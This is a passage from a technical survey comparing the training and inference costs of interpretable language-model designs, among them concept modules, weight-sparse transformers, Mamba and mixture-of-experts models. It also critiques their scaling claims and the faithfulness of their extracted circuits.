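| Hybrid of whole layers | 2.735 | 3.7 × 10²⁰ | 2.716 | 73 billion |
| Hybrid within layers | 2.728 | 3.7 × 10²⁰ | 2.709 | 72 billion |

Mamba's loss is 0.008 nats higher than the transformer's at equal tokens and 0.014 nats lower at equal FLOPs. Mamba uses about 18% fewer FLOPs per token, so it can train on 22% more text with the same compute. The Chinchilla constants predict that this much extra text lowers the loss by 0.019 nats, close to the 0.022 the team measured.

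The usual 6ND estimate of compute would have hidden this reversal. Excluding embeddings, it gives about 3.5 × 10²⁰ FLOPs for both the transformer and Mamba on 60 billion tokens. A team relying on it could have described the equal-token result as FLOP-matched and reported that Mamba was worse. The models' actual compute differs mostly because of attention, which 6ND leaves out.

Gaps this small can easily change, however. In Bae and colleagues' 350-million-parameter models, Mamba was already 0.002 nats ahead of the transformer at equal tokens. The one-billion-parameter comparison also fixed model size. In a separate sweep, Mamba did best with larger models and less text than the transformer, so it might have gained more if each design had used its best size.

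At equal training FLOPs, Mamba reached a lower loss than the transformer but did worse on some tasks after task-specific training. It scored 36.5 on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, while the transformer scored 51.9. On summaries of government reports, Mamba scored 13.1 and the transformer scored 20.6. The team attributes such results to Mamba's bias towards nearby text.

FLOP matching also does not control for memory. When the team replaced the transformer's MLPs with experts, total parameters rose from 0.97 to 3.79 billion, while active parameters and training FLOPs stayed the same. The loss fell by 0.094 nats, more than twice the largest gap between any two designs in the table at equal FLOPs.

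### Guide Labs' concept module

The scaling study by Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs is the largest FLOP-based test of an interpretable design discussed here. It adds a concept module to two kinds of language model and compares each with the same kind of model without the module.

An ordinary transformer passes its final hidden state h directly to the output head. The concept module first splits h into three parts:

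h = k̂ + û + ε

The first part, k̂, is a weighted sum of vectors for 33,732 known concepts, each with a human-readable label. The second part, û, is a weighted sum of vectors for 101,196 unknown concepts, which the model discovers during training and which have no labels in advance. Two small networks compute the weights from h, and every weight is between 0 and 1. The residual, ε, is what remains of h after subtracting k̂ and û.

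As in a Backpack, the score of every possible next token is then a sum, here of three parts. A researcher can calculate exactly how much each concept added to a token's score and can change a concept's strength directly.

The three parts always add up to h, so when the residual is switched on and the model uses its own concept predictions, the head receives the same vector as it would without the module. The constraint acts through training instead. Madsen and colleagues trained the model to predict which labelled concepts appear in each chunk of text. They also randomly dropped part of the residual so that the model couldn't rely on it too much, and for much of the training they replaced some predicted concepts with the correct labels. A small penalty is more plausible for this design than for one that forces all information through labelled concepts, where Barbiero and colleagues found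 a very large loss.

### Why the module's cost depends on the size of the model

Madsen and colleagues count the training FLOPs of a plain model, per token, as

6N + 12 × layers × width × context length

where N excludes embeddings. The second term is attention, counted as if every token attended to the whole context of 4,096 tokens. With the concept module, they add

6 × (2 × width × 33,732) + 6 × (2 × width × 256 + 256 × 101,196)

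The first added term is the network for known concepts, which has one matrix to score them and another to turn the scores back into a hidden state. The second is the network for unknown concepts, which first reduces the hidden state to 256 numbers because full-sized matrices for 101,196 concepts would be very large.

The number of concepts is the same for every model. One part of the module has a fixed size, and the rest grows in proportion to the model's width. Each transformer layer grows with the square of the width, and larger models also have more layers. The module's share of the model therefore falls from large to very small as models grow. The table gives the module's share of the parameters, based on the paper's list of model sizes, and the extra FLOPs per token, from the formula.

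| Plain model | Module's share of parameters after adding it | Extra FLOPs per token |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 89% | 191% |
| 25 million | 79% | 124% |
| 85 million | 55% | 52% |
| 200 million | 38% | 31% |
| 400 million | 26% | 19% |
| 800 million | 18% | 14% |
| 1.5 billion | 12% | 10% |
| 3 billion | 7% | 6% |
| 5 billion | 5% | 4% |

At the scale of Steerling-8B, the module makes up about 4% of the parameters and adds roughly 3% to the FLOPs. At equal FLOPs, a 25-million-parameter model with the module can train on 45% as many tokens as a plain one, while an 800-million-parameter model can train on 87% as many. The measured penalty would therefore be much larger in a study of small models than in a study of large ones, even if the module's only drawback were the compute it uses.

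Madsen and colleagues expect the share to fall below 1% in frontier models. That assumes a frontier model would need no more concepts than a 10-million-parameter one. If developers increased the number of concepts in proportion to model width, the share would fall only as models gained layers.

The percentages would also change if the formula counted the output head, which scores all 100,281 tokens in the vocabulary. In the smallest model, the head would use more FLOPs per token than all the layers together, and counting it would reduce the module's extra compute from 191% to about 84%. The formula also omits the compute for labelling the training text, which Guide Labs did with a separate network of about 0.6 billion parameters. Labelling takes roughly 1.2 billion FLOPs per token, nearly as much as training the 85-million-parameter model with its concept module. For Steerling-8B, labelling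 adds only about 2%, and developers can reuse the same labels for many models.

### Four families at four budgets

The sweep covers four model families: an autoregressive transformer, a diffusion model that fills in masked tokens one block at a time, and a version of each with the concept module. Madsen and colleagues trained each family at four compute budgets, with four to six model sizes per budget. To save compute, they took checkpoints from longer runs and lowered the learning rate to zero from each, so every model finished a proper learning-rate schedule.

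The plain families had budgets of 0.6, 1, 3 and 10 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. The families with concepts had budgets of 1, 3, 11 and 30.9 × 10¹⁹. Madsen and colleagues started the second set higher because the module is larger than the transformer in the smallest models, which made the best size hard to estimate. The lowest and highest budgets in the sweep differ by a factor of about 50, although the paper describes it as covering three orders of magnitude of compute.

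Only two of the budgets, 10¹⁹ and 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, are the same for plain and concept models. Even at these budgets, a run's compute could be up to 15% above or below its target. Given the exponent the study found for the plain autoregressive model, this variation alone can change the loss by about 1% in either direction. A loss penalty of 1% or 2% would be hard to detect without correcting for the difference in compute.

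Fitting a power law to the lowest losses, and separately a Chinchilla formula to all the losses, gave these results, with 90% intervals in brackets:

| Family | Exponent of loss against compute | Irreducible loss, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Autoregressive with concepts | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Diffusion | −0.053 (−0.057 to −0.049) | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
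| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 (−0.075 to −0.069) | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

### Is the penalty small and fixed?

Madsen and colleagues conclude that the module shifts the exponents by a "small, fixed per-backbone offset" and that the interpretability penalty doesn't grow with scale. But a shift in the exponent makes the percentage gap in loss change with compute. With the fitted exponents, each tenfold increase in compute lowers the concept model's loss relative to the plain model's by 2.3% in the autoregressive pair and 4.3% in the diffusion pair. The compute multiplier would fall by 28% and 46%, respectively, over the same increase.

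These results are evidence against the penalty growing with compute, because the concept models' disadvantage shrank over the range of the sweep. But the trend can't continue for long. If it held from 10²⁰ to 10²⁵ FLOPs, the autoregressive multiplier would fall by a factor of about five. A concept model that needed five times the plain model's compute at 10²⁰ FLOPs would then need no extra at 10²⁵, and would overtake the plain model at larger budgets.

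Madsen and colleagues' explanation is that the fixed set of concepts overloads the smallest models. This raises those models' losses, so the curve starts too high and falls too steeply. They therefore say that the exponents for the concept families are probably steeper than the true long-run rate.

The FLOP formula allows a rough check of this explanation. If the best model is trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, its size rises from a little over 200 million parameters at the lowest concept budget to about 1.5 billion at the highest. The module's extra FLOPs then fall from about 30% to 10%, which would steepen the exponent by only about 0.003, compared with observed shifts of 0.010 and 0.019. Most of the change must have another cause. For example, small models could have difficulty learning tens of thousands of concepts while also learning to predict text, or the training settings could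 be responsible, since the study used the same learning rate for every size and family.

The difference in budgets doesn't explain the shift either. Loss curves normally flatten as compute grows, so a family trained at higher budgets should show a gentler slope. The Chinchilla constants give an exponent of −0.060 over the plain models' budgets, exactly what the study found, but −0.055 over the concept models' budgets. The concept models' measured exponent of −0.070 is therefore steeper than expected by 0.015, not just the 0.010 that separates it from the plain models' exponent.

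The fitted irreducible losses are even harder to believe. They imply that, with unlimited compute, adding the module would lower the autoregressive model's loss by 0.66 nats and the diffusion model's by 0.72. But all the families trained on the same text, and the module can't make that text more predictable. The small concept models' poor results probably lowered the fitted values, as Madsen and colleagues suggest in part. The intervals are also wide, and those of the two diffusion families overlap by half a nat.

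For diffusion models, the exponent also depends on how researchers measure the loss. These models have no exact equivalent of next-token loss, so the team estimated one by masking random tokens and averaging the model's errors. On the same plain diffusion models, four ways of averaging gave exponents from −0.039 to −0.071, a wider range than the shift of 0.019 attributed to the module. Each pair used the same measure, so the choice can't explain the whole difference, but a different choice could have changed its size.

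The compute multiplier would show how small the penalty is, but it can't be calculated from the numbers in the paper. The losses at each budget appear only as points on charts. The appendices list model sizes, budgets and exponents, but not the losses or the constants that set the height of each curve. The exponents show how fast the gap changes but not its size, even at the two budgets used for both plain and concept models.

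### The extrapolation to Steerling-8B

Madsen and colleagues also used the small diffusion models with concepts to predict the loss of Steerling-8B, which was trained with 7.6 × 10²² FLOPs, about 250 times the highest budget in the sweep. The Chinchilla formula predicted 2.61 nats and a simple power law predicted about 2.25. The model reached 2.72. The Chinchilla formula was clearly closer, but its error of 0.11 nats is still large in terms of compute, equivalent to a factor of about 1.8 in compute at an exponent of −0.072.

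Some of the error may come from differences in training. Steerling-8B trained on a mixture that included synthetic text, code and mathematics, while the small models trained only on real web text. Steerling-8B also used a different schedule for masking tokens for most of its training.

An accurate prediction of Steerling-8B's loss would show that models with the module scale regularly. It wouldn't show how much the module raises loss at that size, because the paper compares Steerling-8B with public models, not with a version trained the same way without the module.

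The sweep also measured interpretability, which improved with compute. Models trained with larger budgets were better at detecting labelled concepts and at keeping known and unknown concepts separate. The share of each prediction that came from concepts rather than the residual also rose, reaching about 88% in Steerling-8B. That figure includes unknown concepts, so it isn't the share that a person can explain from labels. The vectors for known concepts also matched their labels better.

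With training compute held equal, larger models were better at detecting and separating concepts, while models trained on more tokens had vectors that matched their labels better. The best balance between model size and training tokens therefore depended on which of these properties mattered most, and the size with the lowest loss was a compromise. Two models with equal FLOPs and nearly equal losses can thus differ in interpretability because one is larger and the other was trained on more text.

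### The earlier claim and the case for a repeat

Before the full study, Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) of Guide Labs had made a similar claim in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, calling interpretability a "fixed tax". They trained plain and concept models at three sizes in each of the two families and found nearly parallel loss curves, with a modest constant penalty at equal FLOPs. In the later sweep, the slopes clearly differed.

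Part of the disagreement may come from how Ismail and colleagues counted compute. They used 6ND, where the parameter count N excluded embeddings, and don't say whether N included the concept module. If it didn't, the formula gave a concept model and its plain counterpart the same compute whenever they trained on the same number of tokens. The penalty "at fixed FLOPs" would then have been a penalty at fixed tokens, with the module's own computation left uncounted. The module in their equations also had no residual. Madsen and colleagues later kept one because removing it clearly hurt performance.

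People at Guide Labs, which develops Steerling, wrote both works, and two of them founded the company. They have an interest in showing that the penalty is small, so a repeat by an outside team would be valuable. It would need the same budgets for plain and concept models, several runs of each and a published table of losses. Repeating the autoregressive half of the sweep with five sizes per budget would take about 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs. At the speed Guide Labs achieved when training Steerling-8B, that is around 7,000 hours on a single A100 chip, or less than 5% of the 161,000 chip-hours used to pretrain the full model.

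## Equal wall-clock time on real hardware

A wall-clock-matched comparison gives both architectures the same number of hours on the same chips. Developers pay for chips and hours, so this training budget is the closest to what they actually spend. For designs built from ordinary matrix multiplications, such as Backpacks, it usually gives similar results to a FLOP-matched comparison. The two comparisons can give very different results for weight-sparse transformers, because almost all of their weights are zeros and current chips still multiply by them.

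### Why equal FLOPs can take unequal time

Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, has two kinds of arithmetic unit. Its Tensor Cores multiply whole blocks of numbers and can perform about 989 trillion half-precision FLOPs per second. Its general-purpose CUDA cores can perform about 60 trillion, according to *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. An operation that doesn't suit the Tensor Cores therefore takes roughly 16 times as long, even when the CUDA cores run at peak speed.

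The arithmetic units also need data. If a program carries out F FLOPs and moves B bytes in and out of the chip's main memory, then

time ≥ the larger of F / (peak FLOPs per second) and B / (peak bytes per second)

Each two-byte weight is used in two FLOPs for every token in the batch. With 32 tokens, that is 64 FLOPs per weight, so keeping an H100's Tensor Cores busy would require reading about 31 trillion bytes of weights per second. The H100's memory supplies about 3.35 trillion, so the Tensor Cores are idle nearly 90% of the time. Arithmetic becomes the bottleneck only above about 300 tokens per batch. Training batches are far larger, so arithmetic usually limits training, while memory bandwidth often limits text generation.

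*The Framework Tax* (2023) defines utilisation as the FLOPs per second a program achieves divided by the chip's theoretical peak. If two architectures need equal FLOPs but one reaches 50% utilisation and the other 10%, the second takes five times as long. Much of the difference can come from software. For example, bilinear attention had no kernel of its own, and the early code for Kolmogorov-Arnold networks was slow.

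Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues (2021), in *The Efficiency Misnomer*, gave an early general account of how these measures can rank the same models differently. They compared ordinary transformers with two variants on 64 of Google's TPU chips. Universal Transformers, which apply the same layer repeatedly, did well for their parameter count but poorly for their FLOPs. Switch Transformers, which have many experts, did poorly for their parameter count but well for their FLOPs and speed. Dehghani and colleagues also warned that making a network sparse often cuts its theoretical FLOPs by several orders of magnitude without a comparable gain in speed. For a weight-sparse model, the theoretical FLOPs are the nominal FLOPs. The running time depends on the executed FLOPs, which include multiplications by zero, and on how fast the chip can execute them.

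Wall-clock time is also an imperfect measure because, as Dehghani and colleagues point out, it depends on the programmer's skill and the training recipe as well as the chip and the software. In one of their examples, an image network trained on a short schedule was ahead early on but finished well behind the same network trained on a long schedule. A fair comparison at equal time therefore requires tuning each architecture's schedule to the hours available.

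### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argued that research ideas often win because they suit the available chips and software, not because they are better than the alternatives. Her main example is deep learning. Most of its algorithms existed by the end of the 1980s, but the processors of the time were badly suited to multiplying matrices. Progress came after researchers began using graphics chips designed for video games. In 2012, a team at Google used 16,000 processor cores to classify cats, and a year later another team did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

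Today's chips suit dense matrix multiplication, so a design that relies on other operations can look worse than it is. Hooker describes capsule networks, an alternative design for computer vision, which run reasonably well on general-purpose processors but very slowly on the specialised chips most laboratories use. She writes that a new chip typically costs $30–80 million, takes two to three years to develop, and makes economic sense only if it stays in use for more than three years. Chip companies have little reason to take that risk for an interpretable architecture with no commercial users.

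She was more hopeful about unstructured sparsity, in which the zeros can fall anywhere in a matrix. It was incompatible with the hardware of 2020, but she thought it was reasonable to expect the next few generations of chips or specialised kernels to fix this.

### How OpenAI trains a weight-sparse transformer

A team at OpenAI tested unstructured sparsity as a route to interpretability in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025; ICML 2026). The team reasoned that if a neuron has only a few connections, the model is less able to spread one concept over many neurons, and a person can trace what each neuron does.

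Most of the team's models have eight layers and a width of 2,048, which by the usual formula gives about 403 million weights in the layers. In the sparsest models, only about 1 in 1,000 of these weights is nonzero, or roughly 400,000.

Training starts from an ordinary dense model. After every update, the program keeps the same fraction of weights in every matrix, including the embeddings, choosing those with the largest absolute values and setting the rest to zero. A zero weight can return later if an update makes it large enough. The fraction kept falls steadily over the first half of training, or the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models, and then stays at its target. The program also keeps only about one in four activations.

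The model keeps one dense component, a table that adjusts the score of every possible next token based only on the current token, so the sparse weights don't have to store common token pairs. With the team's vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has 4.2 million entries, about ten times the number of nonzero weights in the sparsest model's layers. The table uses almost no FLOPs because the model looks up one row per token, but including it would greatly increase the sparsest model's count of nonzero parameters.

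The training text was Python code written by two OpenAI language models. It included 10 billion tokens of especially simple and repetitive code and 25 billion tokens closer to ordinary Python.

### What the circuits contain

To measure interpretability, the team wrote 20 small tasks in which the model must choose between two next tokens. In one, it has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string.

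For each task, a pruning algorithm looks for the smallest part of the model that can still do the task with a loss of 0.15 nats. It removes nodes, such as neurons and attention channels, by freezing each one at its average value over the training text. The remaining nodes and the nonzero weights between them are the circuit, and the team measures interpretability by the number of those weights, averaged over the tasks. At any task loss, the circuits in a sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with a similar loss on the training text. The search also takes compute, since the team ran 256 pruning jobs for every combination of model and task, or 5,120 for one model on all 20 tasks.

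The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early MLP layer turns the opening mark into two signals, one for the presence of a quotation mark and one for its type. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

A second circuit determines how many brackets should close a list by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. The team predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and make the model close too few brackets. The complete model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is good evidence that the team understood the mechanism, but they studied only three circuits by hand, spent about a day on each and chose them for their apparent simplicity.

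### The same design under three budgets

If the total number of weights stays fixed, making a model sparser raises its loss and shrinks its circuits, so it becomes more interpretable but less capable. If the number of nonzero weights stays fixed and the model becomes wider, both improve. A wider model has more possible positions for its nonzero weights, and each neuron has fewer of them. The second comparison makes the conflict between capability and interpretability seem to disappear with scale.

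Widening a model appears to add nothing only because a count of nonzero weights leaves out the zeros. The table shows the effect of doubling the width of an eight-layer model with about 400,000 nonzero weights. The figures are calculated from the usual formula and exclude attention scores and embeddings.

| Width | Total weights | Share nonzero | Nominal FLOPs per token | Executed FLOPs per token |
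|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 101 million | 1 in 250 | 0.8 million | 0.2 billion |
| 2,048 | 403 million | 1 in 1,000 | 0.8 million | 0.8 billion |
| 4,096 | 1.6 billion | 1 in 4,000 | 0.8 million | 3.2 billion |

Each doubling of the width quadruples the operations an ordinary chip performs. Training on more text can't replace widening the model, because the team found that extra tokens lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger.

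The team estimates that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more compute than dense models of comparable capability, for both training and inference. This must refer to executed FLOPs, since the team's training code didn't use sparse kernels. The estimate appears in the paper's discussion of limitations without a supporting calculation, so it is best read as an order of magnitude. With the exponent of 0.060 used earlier, a dense model given 100 to 1,000 times more compute would have a loss about 24% to 34% lower. That exponent comes from different text and larger models, but the resulting penalty is still far larger than the few per cent reported for other interpretable designs.

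### How much skipping the zeros could save

The penalty would be smaller in nominal FLOPs. At inference, perfect software could skip the zeros in a model with 1 nonzero weight in 1,000, cutting the multiplications by weights a thousandfold. But the token comparisons in attention involve no weights, and at a width of 2,048 and the team's context of 256 tokens, they take about 1% as many FLOPs as the full weight matrices. They would account for most of the remaining compute and limit the total reduction to about 89-fold.

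Weight sparsity saves less compute in training than in inference. Training a model with N parameters usually takes 6N FLOPs per token: 2N for the forward pass, 2N to send the error signal back to earlier layers, and 2N to combine activations with error signals to find how each weight should change. The last calculation doesn't use the weights, so skipping zero weights can't shorten it and can reduce total training compute by at most a factor of three.

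Training starts with a dense model, which reduces the saving further. If the share of nonzero weights falls linearly from 100% to almost zero over the first half of training, it averages about 25% over the whole run. The table combines these limits. Its figures are calculated, not measured, and the last column assumes that the factor of 100 to 1,000 applies to a model of this shape and sparsity.

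| Case | Compute left | Largest saving | Penalty of 100–1,000 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 1.1% | 89 times | 1.1–11 |
| Training, once the weights are sparse | 34% | 2.9 times | 34–340 |
| Training, with the dense start | 51% | 2.0 times | 51–510 |
| Same, computing changes only for the weights kept | 26% | 3.9 times | 26–260 |
| Same, but sparse almost from the first step | 1.1% | 89 times | 1.1–11 |

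For inference, then, the zeros could account for nearly all of the penalty. For training as the team does it, they account for a factor of only about two. Reaching the last row would require a new training method as well as better software. (Software that also skipped zeros among the activations could save somewhat more in every row.)

### Why GPUs process the zeros

An appendix to *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* explains why these savings are hard to achieve on current chips. Fast matrix software copies a solid rectangular block of numbers from main memory to a small, fast memory on the chip, and the Tensor Cores multiply the whole block at once. If 1 in 1,000 weights is nonzero, a block of 128 by 256 weights contains about 33 nonzero ones. When these are scattered at random, the chance that a block is empty and can be skipped is less than one in 100 trillion.

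The software could fetch only the nonzero weights and send them to the CUDA cores, which don't need blocks. Judging by peak speeds alone, this should be faster whenever fewer than about 6% of the weights are nonzero. The team found that it was faster only below 1%, so fetching scattered numbers seems to slow the computation by roughly another factor of six. If the time then falls in proportion to the number of nonzero weights, a matrix with 1 in 1,000 nonzero would run about ten times faster than a dense one, although it needs only a thousandth of the nominal FLOPs.

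The Tensor Cores support one restricted kind of sparsity, called 2:4, in which at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. This can at most double their speed, and the team measured a smaller gain. At a density of 1 in 1,000, the chip would still process about 500 weights for every nonzero one.

The team thinks new hardware would not remove the whole gap. A chip that can send any weight to any arithmetic unit needs space for the wiring, which leaves less room for arithmetic than on a chip built for dense blocks of weights. They conclude that weight-sparse models can't match the efficiency of dense ones at the level of individual kernels. This argument is about how fast a chip performs useful operations, so it leaves open whether a sparse model could come close in total time by needing far fewer of them.

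Training adds other obstacles. The program must calculate the change to every weight, including those at zero, before it can select which ones to keep. Adam, the optimiser, also stores two running averages for each weight. For 403 million weights at four bytes per number, that is 3.2 gigabytes, while the 400,000 nonzero weights would fit in 1.6 megabytes. When the team stored averages only for the most important weights, training became noticeably worse.

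Some steps take time but add little to the FLOP count. Finding the largest weights and activations took a significant share of the time, because the standard routine sorts the numbers. The team sped this up greatly by repeatedly guessing a threshold and counting how many numbers exceeded it. A researcher who later rewrote the training code reported that the new version ran about three times faster than OpenAI's, so a wall-clock penalty can depend heavily on the programmer.

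### Proposed remedies and newer kernels

The OpenAI team suggests estimating which weights to keep, or choosing them only once every many steps, to avoid computing every weight update at every step. An optimiser that stores less could replace Adam. The team also tried making the model sparse within the first few steps and reached a similar final loss. Other proposals are to revive neurons that no longer activate and to combine weight sparsity with mixture-of-experts, which would let the chip skip large contiguous blocks of weights. The team considers the engineering problems tractable, but built few of these changes into its training code so that it could change the code quickly.

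Kernels for sparse models have improved since then, though mostly for other kinds of sparsity. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026), Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues at Sakana AI and Nvidia made the activations sparse and left the weights dense. A small penalty during training pushed more than 99% of the values inside each MLP to zero. In their 2-billion-parameter model, new kernels sped up the forward pass by 20.5% and training by 21.9%, while average accuracy on seven tests fell from 49.1% to 48.8%.

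The measured speedup was 1.2 times, much smaller than expected from the reduction in FLOPs. The MLPs have three weight matrices, and the kernels compute the first in full and skip nearly all the work for the other two. If MLPs account for between two thirds and four fifths of a model's FLOPs, this removes about half of the total and should make the forward pass 1.8 to 2.1 times faster. The speedup also depended on model size, and the 0.5-billion-parameter model trained 1.5% slower with the new kernels.

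A real speed-up can be too small to make up for the increase in training loss that comes with it. Cetin and colleagues found that training loss rose by less than 2%, which they call negligible, at settings up to slightly stronger than the one they recommend. If loss falls with compute as a power law with an exponent of 0.060, recovering a full 2% would take about 1.4 times the compute, which is more than the 22% gain in speed saves.

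Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating GPU Inference of Large Language Models*, worked on weight sparsity with half the weights at zero. They rearrange the nonzero weights to fit the 2:4 pattern, which leaves less than 1% of them for the slower CUDA cores. They claim their kernel is the first for this kind of sparsity to beat dense multiplication on GPUs with high-bandwidth memory, such as the H100. It is faster only when a model generates text in small batches of 16 or 32, when reading the weights takes most of the time. With large batches it is slower than dense multiplication, so it probably wouldn't speed up training. It also loses its advantage over an older sparse kernel when the matrices are very sparse.

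After six years, Hooker's prediction has only partly come true, least of all for training very sparse models. Barez and colleagues still say that weight-sparse training needs substantially more compute than ordinary training.

### Sparse circuits from dense models

Another way to reduce training compute is to train a dense model and look for sparse circuits afterwards, which would avoid pretraining a special interpretable model. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a short post by a member of the OpenAI team, describes that pretraining as a downside the team accepts because the resulting circuits are so clean. The post defends sparse weights as a very straightforward way to guarantee sparse connections, but says they come "at a terrible cost" in training.

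In a first attempt to connect the two kinds of model, the team trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with small translators called bridges between their layers. They then found the signal for single or double quotation marks in the sparse model, changed it, and carried the change across to the dense model, which became much more likely to close the string with the other mark. A similar test on a different task had a weaker effect. The method still requires training a sparse model.

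Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, avoid that step. They approximate each weight matrix W of an already trained dense model by a product AB of two sparse matrices. Each unit between A and B reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs, much like a neuron in a weight-sparse model. When they replaced a single matrix, the method matched the accuracy of trained alternatives with less than 1% of the data, and its circuits generally needed fewer connections. Small errors add up when every matrix is replaced at once, so they had to retrain the nonzero values when they replaced all 48 matrices of GPT-2 small.

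If such circuits prove as informative as those in a model trained to be sparse, the factor of 100 to 1,000 will matter much less, because people would use an ordinary model. However, because AB only roughly equals W, the result would be an approximation. Yan and colleagues also judge their circuits by freezing the rest of the model, a kind of test that has since become controversial for weight-sparse models.

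### Whether the circuits are faithful

A circuit is faithful if it does its task in the same way as the complete model. In 2026, a researcher in a fellowship programme at Anthropic repeated the main OpenAI experiments on a collection of simple stories and found reasons to doubt that the circuits were faithful. Sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense model on two of three tasks, with a weaker and less consistent advantage on the third. The circuits looked interpretable, but the pruning method could also find circuits for things the model didn't do.

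In the clearest test, the researcher replaced a sensible task, choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, with a nonsensical one, choosing "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. A model has no reason to learn this rule from stories, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it more than 95% of the time. The sensible task needed about 10 nodes.

Another test used sentences with two names, in which the right pronoun matched the first name. The researcher pruned the model on sentences with one man's name and one woman's name. On these, a circuit can succeed by using only the second name and choosing the opposite pronoun, but that shortcut fails when both names have the same gender. On same-gender sentences, the complete model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, but many of the resulting circuits gave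 the right pronoun a probability near zero on those same-gender sentences. Some nodes also changed their role, including one that responded to men's names in the complete model and to women's names after pruning.

These failures can happen because pruning chooses which nodes to freeze by how well the remaining ones perform. It can select nodes that happen to help when frozen, even if the complete model never works that way. A researcher who studies how to split weights into components replied that his field had seen similar problems. He recommended freezing random or deliberately unhelpful sets of the unused nodes, so that a circuit has to work whatever the rest of the model does.

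The OpenAI team had already acknowledged that its circuits don't pass the strictest tests of faithfulness. They argued that freezing nodes at their averages was unlikely to make circuits look better than they are, because disturbing a model usually harms it. This argument is reasonable for a randomly chosen disturbance, but weaker for one that an algorithm has selected from many possibilities. The researcher who ran the replication froze nodes at zero instead, after finding that this usually gave smaller circuits, but later thought that averages might have been more faithful, though the circuits would have had around 100 nodes. OpenAI's bracket circuit correctly predicted mistakes in the complete model, which an unfaithful circuit would be unlikely to do.

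The researcher blames the pruning method and draws no conclusion about weight-sparse training. But the figure of 16 depends on that method. If pruning understates the size of dense and sparse circuits equally, the ratio could still be correct, but someone would have to repeat the comparison with a stricter test to find out.

Evidence that doesn't depend on pruning also favours the sparse models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* tests whether a short description of when a weight matters holds up on new text. It finds reliable descriptions for about 15% and 10% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, about 1% in one dense model and almost none in another. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, an ICML 2026 paper, uses a similar method and reports higher figures but a smaller relative advantage: 17–35% for sparse models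 and 5–9% for dense ones. Even in the best case, about two thirds of a sparse model's nonzero weights remain unexplained.

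## Equal inference cost

A comparison at equal inference cost gives both architectures the same resources to run the trained model. It matters most to a developer with many users, who may spend more running a model than training it. But inference cost has several parts, and an interpretable model can match its baseline on one while needing several times as much of another.

### The parts of inference cost

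FLOPs per token depend mainly on a model's active parameters, while the memory for its weights depends on its total parameters.

A transformer also needs memory for the key and value vectors of every earlier token, which it keeps so that it doesn't have to recompute them. In a standard design, this cache holds 2 × layers × width numbers per token. A model with 32 layers and a width of 3,072 stores about 393 kilobytes per token at two bytes per number, or 1.6 gigabytes for a text of 4,096 tokens. If the model has 4.1 billion parameters, its weights take up 8.2 gigabytes, about as much as the caches for five such texts. Designs that change only the MLPs don't change the cache. Riggs's bilinear attention would enlarge it by half, since each token has two keys and one value.

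Latency is the time a user waits for a token, and throughput is the number of tokens per second that a machine produces for all its users. The weights of a dense model with 8 billion parameters fill 16 gigabytes. An H100 needs about 4.8 milliseconds to read them, so a single user can get at most about 210 tokens per second. The arithmetic for one token would take less than 0.02 milliseconds. Processing many users' tokens in one batch lets the chip read each weight once for all of them, which raises throughput.

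In a mixture-of-experts model, the number of weights the chip has to read depends on the batch size. Suppose each layer has eight experts and uses two per token. A single token uses a quarter of the expert weights. If routing is even and independent across tokens, a batch of four uses about 68% of them, a batch of eight 90% and a batch of 16 99%. A design with few active parameters can therefore have low latency for one user but lose most of that advantage on a moderately busy server. At very large batches, above roughly 1,200 tokens in this example, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck and active parameters matter again. The threshold is this high because each expert processes only a quarter of the batch.

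### Why small experts might have one meaning

A mixture-of-experts layer is mathematically a very wide MLP with most of its neurons inactive. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) shows this by joining the experts' neurons into one long list and multiplying each by its expert's routing score, the weight the model gives that expert for the current token. This sets every neuron of an unselected expert to zero. A wide layer can give more features their own neurons, and sparse activity reduces interference between them. Widening an ordinary MLP would also help, but every token would then use the extra weights.

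Ordinary expert models may already get some of this benefit. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst and Lee (2026) conclude that these models are inherently interpretable at the level of whole experts. They also tested how well a classifier could detect a concept from a few neurons. They report that with only one neuron, the classifier scored near-perfectly for many concepts in expert models but did poorly on dense models.

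Eight or even 64 experts are far fewer than the concepts a language model uses, so each expert has to cover unrelated subjects. *Monet* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) tries to solve this by giving every layer 262,144 experts. Storing that many separately would be impractical, because with the expert size in the paper's 1.4-billion-parameter model, one layer would need about 17 billion weights.

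Monet builds its experts from interchangeable halves instead. In the version that Park and colleagues call horizontal, expert (i, j) is

E_ij(x) = V_j σ(U_i x + b_i) + c_j

where σ is the activation function, U_i is one of 512 bottom halves and V_j one of 512 top halves. Any bottom half can go with any top half, which gives 512 × 512 = 262,144 experts from about 34 million weights. A vertical version splits each expert into left and right halves. The routing score of an expert is the product of the scores of its two halves, so each routing head computes 1,024 scores instead of 262,144.

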